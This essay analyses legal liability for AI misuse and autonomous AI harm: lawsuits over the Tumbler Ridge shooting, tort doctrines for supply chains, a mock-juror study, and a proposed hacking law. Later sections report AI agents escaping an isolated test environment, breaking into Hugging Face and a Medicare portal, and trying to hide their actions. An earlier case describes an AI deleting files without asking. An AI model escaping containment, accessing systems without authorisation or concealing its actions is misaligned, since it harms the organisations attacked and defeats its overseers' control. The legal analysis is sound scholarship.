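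Victims of an anonymous attacker can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order internet companies to hand over identifying records. This sometimes works. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over a scheme that sold access to its AI services with the safeguards bypassed. Two months later it named four of them, based in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. But Microsoft has its own investigators, unlike a hospital or a pensioner.

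Most cybercriminals seem to escape. *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report by the think tank Third Way, estimated that about 0.3% of the cyber incidents reported to the FBI's complaint centre led to any enforcement action. Allowing for unreported crimes, it put the rate nearer 0.05%. Convictions must be rarer still, since not every arrest leads to one. The figures are old and rough, and they measure incidents, not criminals. One person may commit a thousand frauds before being arrested, so a prolific criminal's chance of eventually being caught is higher than 0.3%.

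If a thief has a 0.3% chance of having to pay damages, the expected payment for $500,000 of harm is $1,500. In theory, a court could make up for the thieves who escape by charging more to those who are caught. But it would have to multiply the damages by about 333, to $167 million, which hardly any thief could pay.

AI companies' own reports of misuse are consistent with this. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks misusing its models since February 2024. The companies closed accounts and shared information, but neither company announced in these reports that anyone had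 been charged. Police may have acted later or in secret, and the reports cover only the misuse the companies noticed.

Krook proposes a new offence for users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. It would make some prosecutions easier, but only once the police had found a suspect. He also describes how an anonymous user's AI agent could hire people online to do physical tasks. The police might then find only the hired workers, who may lack criminal intent because they did not know they were helping with a crime.

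An attacker abroad may be easy to identify but impossible to bring to court. A victim can win a default judgment if the attacker doesn't appear, but can collect only from assets in a country that will enforce the judgment. Prosecutors can bring charges and wait for the suspect to travel to a country that will arrest or extradite them. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. Charges and sanctions can restrict suspects' travel and finances, but they don't compensate victims.

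### Victims who sue the AI company instead

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence. It didn't tell the police, and she opened a second account.

The victims allege in their complaints that OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that company leaders overruled it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI says the threat didn't meet its threshold for a report, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting police. Families and other victims filed seven suits in April, and 30 more followed in early September. The province's premier blamed OpenAI for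 the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). By then the company faced more than 50 suits over deaths and other harm to consumers, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026), so most of them concerned this attack.

In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits. Its two main arguments were that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It had earlier argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they raise questions about that province's police, schools and firearms rules (Weichel, 2026,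 *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under the province's wrongful death rules some families might recover little more than funeral costs.

OpenAI faces similar claims over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. The suspect survived, and prosecutors charged him with murder. A widow says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack and argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In one of the Florida cases, OpenAI responded that it couldn't have known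 what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI staff had read some of the conversations.

No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for either attack. But the suits show that when the user can't pay, victims and their lawyers look for a legal theory that would make the next party in the chain liable.

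### When a criminal acts between the developer and the victim

A careless supplier can still be liable when somebody else commits a crime. If a storage company leaves its gate unlocked and a thief empties the units, the company can't escape liability by blaming the thief, because the lock was meant to prevent theft. American courts generally hold that a crime doesn't break the chain of proximate cause if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Misuse of AI is foreseeable in general, since developers test for it and publish reports about it.

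The victim must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care. To decide this, courts distinguish between creating a danger and failing to stop one that someone else created. A passer-by who overhears a threat generally has no duty to report it, but a special relationship can create a duty to act. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. McIntyre reports OpenAI's reply that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

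That reply is correct, but a court could extend the duty by analogy. A better reason for caution is that a broad duty would expose many harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and a filter catches all ten while wrongly flagging only one harmless user in 10,000. The company then has a list of about 10,010 people, of whom only ten are planning an attack. Human reviewers could shorten the list, as OpenAI's apparently did, but they would have to read thousands of private conversations. A narrower duty might apply only after trained staff have concluded that a specific threat is credible. It would cover what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege, but a company could avoid it by never having staff review conversations for threats.

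The claim that ChatGPT itself gave harmful answers is different because it concerns how OpenAI designed the product. Under this theory, OpenAI could have met its duty by training the model to respond safely, without identifying the user to anyone. Decentralists should find this theory much easier to accept than the first.

### Aiding and abetting

Victims can also try to show that the developer helped the criminal, but this requires far more than carelessness. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for hosting the group. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies, holding that civil aiding and abetting required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*). The companies weren't liable just because they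 knew that terrorists used their platforms and did too little about it.

The Court applied similar reasoning in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun makers knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers for the drug cartels. The Court held, again unanimously, that Mexico had mostly alleged indifference to the dealers' crimes and hadn't plausibly alleged that the makers joined in them.

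Criminal law also requires intent to help. Just Security compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited adverts for prostitution and coached the advertisers, and several of its officers were convicted at trial or pleaded guilty. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it treated them like any other customer, and prosecutors dropped the case during the trial. The comparison suggests looking at how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and whether the company built its business around them.

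A developer of a general model resembles FedEx on the last two. The first is less clear, because a chatbot can tailor its help to one person's plan, which a delivery company never does. But the tailoring is automatic, and the legal test is the company's intent. A business that removed a model's refusals and sold the result to fraudsters would look much more like Backpage. Developers may also invoke a related principle in copyright law for products with substantial lawful uses, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency*.

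Some crimes require only recklessness, so a company that knew of a specific danger and carried on could be guilty of one. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but the jury acquitted. Florida may test how far this goes with AI. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 after widening an investigation to possible criminal charges. In September he called for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (WFSU, 2026). The request suggests that he doubts present law is enough.

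*Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* help AI developers less than they might seem to, because both were about aiding and abetting. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege negligence, which doesn't require them to prove that OpenAI wanted anyone to die.

### What a gun maker's immunity would leave

Mexico had to argue aiding and abetting because a 2005 US federal law blocks most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products. Victims can still sue over a design defect, but if somebody fired the gun in a criminal act, the law generally treats that act as the sole cause of the injury. They can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook used this exception against Remington over its advertising, and its insurers paid $73 million in 2022. Victims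 can also sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it.

Two developers might each have a model that helps someone attack a hospital. One tested its model thoroughly and trained it to refuse, but the attacker found a way around the refusals. The other left the attacker's account open after its own staff reported that the customer was dangerous.

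| Legal test | Careful developer, safeguards bypassed | Developer that ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably not liable | Probably liable, if a court finds a duty of care |
| Aiding and abetting | Not liable | Probably not liable, without evidence that it meant to help |
| Immunity like the gun makers' | Not liable | Perhaps liable for negligent entrustment |

OpenAI's position in the Tumbler Ridge cases is between the two, because it closed the first account. A claim like negligent entrustment would depend on whether OpenAI knew, or should have known, that the second account belonged to the same person. So even a liability shield like the gun industry's could give developers a reason to identify their users.

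Under all three tests, victims get no compensation from anyone if the developer was careful. Under strict or residual liability, the developer would have to compensate them, even though it may have done everything it reasonably could.

### Whether users can be anonymous and still answerable

User liability works against people who mean harm only if somebody has recorded who they are, which could bring back the identity checks that Buterin wants to avoid.

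Courts can also make an AI company's records more public than users expect. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, apart from narrow redactions and material about weapons, which the parties must still discuss. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to show that the federal law protecting stored electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. The public has an obvious interest in these conversations, but the judge's reasoning might make it harder to keep other users' conversations private once somebody sues.

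The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because only suing or prosecuting an attacker requires knowing who they are. A company can ban somebody if it can recognise them when they come back, and it can compensate a victim if it has the money.

Methods for recognizing returning users without knowing their names are fairly well developed. In 2024 Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which a trusted body would issue once to each person. The holder would have a fixed pseudonym on each website, different for every site, so that two sites couldn't link their records of the same person. A banned user who tried to open a second account would show the same pseudonym and be refused. This might have kept Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, though it wouldn't have identified her to the police, and she could have turned to another service. By the end of 2026, European Union countries must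 offer residents a digital identity wallet that is meant to support pseudonyms, which would provide part of the necessary infrastructure. Stolen and borrowed credentials would remain a problem, as they are for banks.

A court could learn a user's name if the credential used a group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. An issuer checks each person's passport and gives them a secret signing key. When they use a model, the software signs the session, and the AI company can verify that a group member signed it but can't tell which one. A separate keyholder can identify the signer. If someone uses the model to rob a hospital, the hospital takes the stored signature to a judge, who orders the keyholder to reveal who signed it.

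This kind of credential comes closest to an answer for a decentralist who wants users to be liable. The mathematics is mature and has international standards, but no major AI company is known to identify its users this way, and the institutions to run it don't exist. Whoever holds the opening key, which reveals a user's identity, could unmask dissidents as easily as thieves. Designers can split the key among several bodies so that none can use it alone, but a government that controlled all of them could still abuse it. It is also unsettled which country's judges could ask for a user's identity. Attackers who run a model on their own computers would not need a credential.

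Users could make deposits like those in Crapis and Buterin's proposal without giving their names, but the deposits wouldn't compensate victims, and losing the money wouldn't deter someone who planned to die. An insurer could know the customer's name and keep it from the AI company, but liability policies normally exclude harm that the policyholder intended, and California law bars insurers from paying for it. A legislature could copy Britain's compulsory motor insurance, which compensates a stranger whom a driver injures on purpose. Nobody has set up anything like this for AI users, and insurers would have little idea what to charge.

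Buterin prefers stronger defences, which work without identifying the attacker. A hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software is safer from every thief, including foreign ones. Such repairs are routine, though many organisations make them late, and the potential victims usually pay for them. Defences against physical attacks are much less developed, and a town can't protect a school with a software update. Better defences also don't compensate the victims of attacks that succeed.

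### Governments and militaries

A government that misuses AI may be identifiable and rich, but the law often prevents victims from suing it. American courts generally can't hear claims against foreign states. One exception covers some injuries that happen in the United States, but hacking from abroad can fall outside it. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by an American citizen in Maryland who alleged that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer. The court held that the exception required the whole wrong to take place in the United States, and Ethiopia's part had taken place abroad.

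The American government accepts liability for many ordinary accidents, such as a collision caused by a careless postal driver. It remains immune from suits over policy decisions and wartime combat, and since 1950 the Supreme Court has generally barred service members from suing over service-related injuries. A soldier injured by a badly chosen military AI system would probably have no claim against the army. This supports Buterin's admission that liability doesn't solve the problem of militaries.

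Victims may have a better chance of recovering damages from the supplier. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, claimed immunity when WhatsApp sued it over attacks on WhatsApp users, but an American appeals court rejected the claim in 2021. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $4 million. American military contractors have stronger protection. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor can usually avoid liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

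That defence would suit a developer that builds a targeting system to the Pentagon's specifications, but it seems a poor fit for one that designs a general-purpose model for everyone and also sells it to the military.

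## Harm with many contributors, or with no human who intended it

Even when victims can find every company involved and every company can pay, the victims still have to show who caused the harm. The bakery's staff had only three parties to consider, but AI supply chains can involve more.

Suppose a developer trains the general model, and a specialist firm fine-tunes it on refrigeration manuals. A software firm builds the assistant on the specialist's version. A facilities company runs the assistant for its clients, including the warehouse, whose manager asks for a lower electricity bill. Each of the five does something slightly careless.

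| Party | What it did | What the staff must prove | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained a model that shuts down machines that look idle | It should have noticed the habit and could have trained it away | Three other businesses came between the model and the warehouse |
| Specialist firm | Left the safety chapters out of the training data | With those chapters, the model would have left the fans on | The flaw was in the original model |
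| Software firm | Gave the assistant control of the fans without a lock | A cheap lock would have prevented the explosion | The facilities company would have switched the lock off |
| Facilities company | Muted the assistant's alerts | Somebody would have read an alert in time | The manager would have ignored it |
| Warehouse | Put off repairing the ammonia leak | A careful business would have repaired it | The leak was harmless while the fans ran |

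The explosion would not have happened if any one of the five mistakes had been avoided, so each mistake is a cause in the ordinary legal sense. The law doesn't limit how many causes a harm can have, and the staff don't have to choose the most important one. But they do have to prove carelessness separately for each mistake, mostly from records that the defendants hold.

The defences in the last column can also let each party use the other's mistake to deny that its own caused the harm. Lawyers know a similar puzzle, in which a hire car has faulty brakes and the driver never touches the pedal. The hire company says working brakes would have made no difference, and the driver says the same about pressing the pedal. Similarly, the software firm can argue that a lock would have been useless because the facilities company would have disabled it. Courts have ways around this problem, such as asking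 whether each mistake was a substantial factor in the harm, but apply them inconsistently.

The muted alerts probably wouldn't protect the developer, because courts usually regard ordinary carelessness by later parties as foreseeable. The Institute for Law & AI warns that existing law may treat a hostile person's misuse or alteration of a model as an intervening cause, which would end the developer's liability, but nobody in this chain is hostile.

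### Dividing the damages

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame, as Colorado's new discrimination law requires for developers and deployers. The amount the victim receives then depends on whether each defendant owes only its own share (proportionate liability) or the victim can collect the whole award from any one of them (joint and several liability).

Suppose one baker has $1 million of injuries. The software firm is bankrupt, and the warehouse has only $50,000.

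| Party | Fault | Pays under proportionate liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5% | $50,000 | $118,750 |
| Specialist firm | 15% | $150,000 | $356,250 |
| Software firm | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| Facilities company | 20% | $200,000 | $475,000 |
| Warehouse | 20% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Baker receives | | $450,000 | $1,000,000 |

The last column assumes that the solvent companies cover the missing $550,000 in proportion to their fault. Nguyen and colleagues find that American law divides an uncollectable share this way more often than equally. In one California case, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault bore 20% and 80% of the loss.

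The baker could also demand the whole million from the developer, which would then have to recover what it could from the others. That seems harsh on a company with 5% of the fault, but somebody has to bear the $550,000, and the baker did nothing wrong.

As a compromise, many states apply joint liability only to a defendant with at least half of the fault, or in some states more than half. This works badly for long supply chains. Nobody in the example reaches 50%, so the baker would be back to $450,000. Each extra company in the chain tends to reduce everyone else's percentage, so a developer could lower its risk of joint liability just by selling through more intermediaries.

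The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes a model bill that would make all the frontier developers in a chain jointly and severally liable, then divide the cost according to what each contributed. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version. The bill exempts deployers and users. Victims of a catastrophe would not have to trace fault through every business that handled the model, but the bill seems a poor rule for the warehouse, where the software firm made the largest mistake and could most easily have corrected it.

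### When nobody can tell which company did it

Dividing fault requires knowing what each party did. Suppose the warehouse runs two carelessly designed assistants from different companies, and neither keeps a log of its commands. One of them switched off the fans, but the baker can't prove which. The chance that any one company's assistant did it is only 50%, and a civil claim normally requires more than 50%.

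California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar case in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from. The court made each hunter prove that the pellet wasn't his. Neither could, so both were liable.

Shifting the burden of proof in this way would suit the case of the two assistants, because the companies could have kept logs and the baker couldn't. It would also give companies a reason to keep them. But the rule applies only if every defendant was careless, so it wouldn't help the baker if only one company was. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by letting a court presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

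Burden-shifting becomes unfair when there are hundreds of possible culprits, because most of them had nothing to do with the victim. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. It caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. Around 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and by then Judith Sindell couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. California's Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES. Each would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

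Over many cases, each maker should then pay for roughly the harm it caused. This assumes that every pill is equally dangerous, and AI models rarely are. Suppose thousands of pensioners lose $100 million to fraudulent emails written by chatbots, and nobody can trace individual emails to a particular model. Fraudsters try three models in proportion to their market shares.

| Model | Market share | Fraudulent requests it fulfils | Share of the harm it contributed |
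|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | 9% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 36% |

Market-share liability would charge A's developer $50 million for about $9 million of harm. The developer would get almost no credit for the money it spent on good refusals. A court could weight the shares by how often each model refuses, but the parties would have to agree on a test, and fraudsters don't spread their requests evenly across models. Most attempts to extend *Sindell* beyond DES have failed because the products differed, and models differ far more than most products do.

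The comparison works better for open-weight models. If fifty firms host copies of one published model, a victim might know which model generated an email but not which firm was running the model. The copies are as alike as the DES pills, at least until each firm adds its own filters.

### How mock jurors divide the fault

All of this assumes that jurors can assign sensible percentages of fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when jurors want to blame the AI itself, which can't be sued or pay damages.

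In an experiment reported in November 2026, 199 Americans recruited online each read two of four invented cases. None of the cases involved deliberate harm by the AI's user. One was about a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping, another about a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney trouble, and a third about a manuscript that leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system. In the fourth, an AI system deleted business files without asking, after the man responsible for the server had ignored two emails recommending backups.

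Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. After the researchers told them that an AI system isn't a legal person, they divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned some of the rules for converting fault into payments and divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. They did so most often for the leaked manuscript (40% of answers) and the deleted files (37%), and least often for the weight-loss plan (10%). People who thought their everyday AI systems had minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI. One participant said the AI deserved most of the blame for the deleted files because it hadn't checked with anyone first.

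What matters for victims is where that blame goes once the AI is out of the case. Three participants had all given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, they did quite different things:

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
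| Moved blame from the deployer to the others | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the deployer should absorb all the AI's blame, as an employer absorbs an employee's, then 71 of 97 answers (73%) wrongly put some of it on the victim or the user. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, only 26 of 95 answers (27%) put too much on them. The lower figure seems the fairer measure of bias, because a juror who raises everyone's share in proportion hasn't favored the deployer. Even so, a victim in the last row of the table would lose a quarter of the damages.

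The researchers also tested whether jurors would change their findings of fault after seeing what each party would have to pay. For example, a juror who learns that a deployer pays all the damages if it is 51% at fault might raise its share of fault from 45% to 51%. Among participants who saw a rule with such a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One participant raised a deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had promised to keep the data safe, though the case description mentioned no such promise.

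Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. The evidence for this is fairly thin. The estimated shift under the 51% rule, which bars compensation for victims more than 50% at fault, was 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 14.9), so the effect could be negligible or quite large. Best and Donohue (2012) compared real verdicts and found that juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% at fault in states with such a rule. Their comparison couldn't prove that the rule was the reason, but it suggests that real jurors may respond to thresholds.

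The participants also worked alone from short descriptions, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors. The study treated the developer and deployer as one company, so it can't show how jurors would divide fault among the five parties in the warehouse chain. Joint liability wouldn't help victims when the blame shifts only to them, as it did in 24% of the answers that had blamed the AI.

### When the company is its own user

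During 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers when no customer had asked them for anything, whereas in the file-deletion case somebody had asked the AI to do something.

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents had done it. The agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Reuters later reported that the agents had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company.

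The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarises an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. More than 1,200 agents used a message board that nobody had authorised and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

The previous month, an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed that its models, too, had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026).

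OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user in both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, so Buterin's rule, its rivals and every method of dividing fault would assign any liability to OpenAI, which can afford to pay. Nobody has to work out what each of the 700 agents did. It is uncertain whether anyone at OpenAI did something the law forbids.

### A hacking law that looks for intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American hacking law, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Some of its offences cover damage that a hacker causes recklessly or even by accident, but only if the hacker accessed the computer intentionally.

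Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that the Justice Department tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider charges under current law.

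Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the gap at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He testified that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment".

Substituting AI agents for employees matters so much because a company has no mind of its own. American criminal law usually attributes an employee's intent to the company if the employee was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit it. An AI agent isn't an employee or a legal person, so there is no guilty mind to attribute. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the agents even tried to hide what they had done, which prosecutors would use as evidence of guilt if employees had done it.

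Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, told Johnson that the first company whose agents escaped could say it hadn't known this was possible, but that no company can say so after the third or fourth case. This is a good argument that the companies now know about the risk, but it is weaker under the hacking law, because knowing that something might happen isn't the same as intending it. A delivery company with a thousand drivers knows that one of them will probably hit somebody this year, but it doesn't intend the accident.

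The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would close the gap by treating whatever an AI does as the act of the company that deployed it. If the offence required intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. Weil's Rhode Island bill does something similar for civil claims. Doing this in criminal trials would be drastic, because a company could be convicted even if everyone who worked there had been careful.

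Ohm put more weight on civil law. He recommended using state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive practices, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Victims can also sue under the hacking law, but they must show that the defendant violated it, so they face the same problem with intent.

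Negligence doesn't require intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* predicts that most lawsuits will be about whether the company took precautions against foreseeable harm. Foreseeability should become easier to prove as incidents accumulate, so Kajunju's point about repeated escapes is much stronger in a negligence case than in a criminal one. A California statute stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

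A hacked company may have the most trouble recovering its losses, because negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial ones, such as the investigators and repairs Hugging Face presumably had to pay for. Australia could have a different difficulty, since damages for a breach with minor effects would be too small to worry OpenAI and wouldn't reflect how much worse the same failure could have been.

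### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The day after Ohm testified, Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. As 葉 describes it, the bill has separate tests for the two kinds of defendant:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.

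Either could face both criminal charges and civil claims. The bill would let state attorneys general, as well as the federal one, bring cases, including for conspiracies and attempts. Murphy said executives might go to prison. The existing hacking law provides for fines and prison sentences. The maximum sentence for a first offence ranges from one year for simple unauthorised access to ten years for intentional damage.

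The operator's test is awkward because recklessness normally describes a person who knows about a serious risk and ignores it, not software. Hawley had said beforehand that users would be liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call, so courts might ask whether the operator knew the agent could well start hacking and ran it anyway.

The developer's test is stricter. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and American law seldom sends people to prison for serious crimes on that basis. It also does little to narrow the offence, because almost any capable model can now do some hacking and its developer should know that. Most cases would therefore be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. Hawley had spoken of reckless design, which would be harder to prove. The choice between negligence and recklessness could decide whether an engineer who made an honest mistake about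 a test environment might be charged.

### Applying the act

The act couldn't be used to punish anyone for the events of 2026, because the US Constitution forbids criminal laws that apply to past conduct. But those events show how the two tests would work.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would be both operator and developer. As the developer, it had deliberately left safeguards off. It could answer that nobody can measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try, and that the isolated environment was the safeguard. That is a reasonable way to run a test if the isolation is good. A jury would have to decide whether it was good enough for more than a thousand agents, and whether OpenAI responded properly when the isolation failed. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Hawley has already called both the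 test and the company's reported failure to respond "reckless".

The operator's test would be harder for prosecutors to meet, since they would have to prove what OpenAI's staff actually knew. The Medicare breach in June could be important evidence. If the staff who ran the July test had heard that an agent broke into a government portal, they knew the risk was real. If OpenAI discovered the breach only later, it could say that July was its first warning.

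For the Medicare breach, OpenAI could more plausibly claim that it had no warning. That defence might succeed under the operator's test, but probably not under the developer's, because by June the company should have known that its agents could hack. The act would also depend on victims and prosecutors finding out about the harm. The Australian government couldn't have sued anyone in July over a breach it heard about in September. Senator Ruben Gallego complained at the hearing that the industry has no compulsory reporting of rogue models, a problem neither test addresses.

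The act would work differently for an ordinary customer. Axios described a case in which an Australian's agent allegedly removed another customer's booking for a fitness class. If that had happened in the United States, the customer who sent the agent would be the operator. He wouldn't be liable, because he wanted a place in the class and had no reason to expect a crime. The developer would be liable if it had no reasonable safeguard against its agent breaking into websites. A customer would be more likely to be liable if he had watched the agent hack another site and then told it to get him into the class by any means necessary.

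The hacking law would also have to cover what the agent did. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access only by entering an off-limits part of a computer, not by misusing information they were entitled to see, as PYMNTS explains. An agent that cancelled a stranger's booking probably entered an off-limits part. If it had only used the customer's own account to reserve ten classes he didn't mean to attend, that would not be hacking.

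For accidents like this one, the act would put most of the liability on developers, because customers rarely know enough to be reckless. Buterin proposed nearly the opposite. Holding developers liable may also be the only workable approach when many customers' agents act together. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI. If they had belonged to 700 customers, each would have unknowingly contributed a tiny part of the attack. If customers were liable, Hugging Face would have had to sue 700 people, most of whom had done nothing careless.

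### Whether liable users would choose tools over agents

People quickly took up AI agents that act alone in 2026, although Buterin had hoped that user liability would lead them to prefer tools they direct. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). In December OpenAI opened its personal agents, which can send emails and buy things, to customers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

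The growth of consumer agents doesn't refute Buterin, because no country has tried strong user liability for AI agents. Customers can in principle be sued for negligence, but few have been, and most probably never think about it. People are adopting agents when they don't expect to pay for the harm, as Buterin would have predicted.

Whether liability would change which agent users choose depends on how much harm the agents are likely to do. Suppose an agent that acts alone is worth $1,500 a year to its user, while one that asks for approval is worth $1,000 because answering takes time. The independent agent has an extra 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $20,000 of harm to a stranger. Strict liability for that extra risk would cost its user $20 a year on average, much less than the $500 of convenience lost by switching. The extra risk would have to reach 2.5% a year before the user switched.

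With 10 million users, that small risk would cause $200 million of harm a year. But the users would gain $5 billion from not having to answer questions, so by Shavell's standard they would be right to keep the independent agents. Liability gives people a reason to choose tools over independent agents only where autonomy does more harm than good, as in the warehouse. Someone who wants people to stay in control for other reasons would need a different policy.

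Negligence law might encourage users to leave AI agents unsupervised. A person who approves each step has seen what the AI was about to do, and a victim's lawyer can ask why they approved it, whereas a person who let the agent run can say they did not know. The user who paid less attention could then have the better defence, unless courts decided that leaving an agent unsupervised is itself careless. They probably would for an agent that controls industrial machinery, but they might not for one that books fitness classes, because supervising every click would take longer than making the booking.

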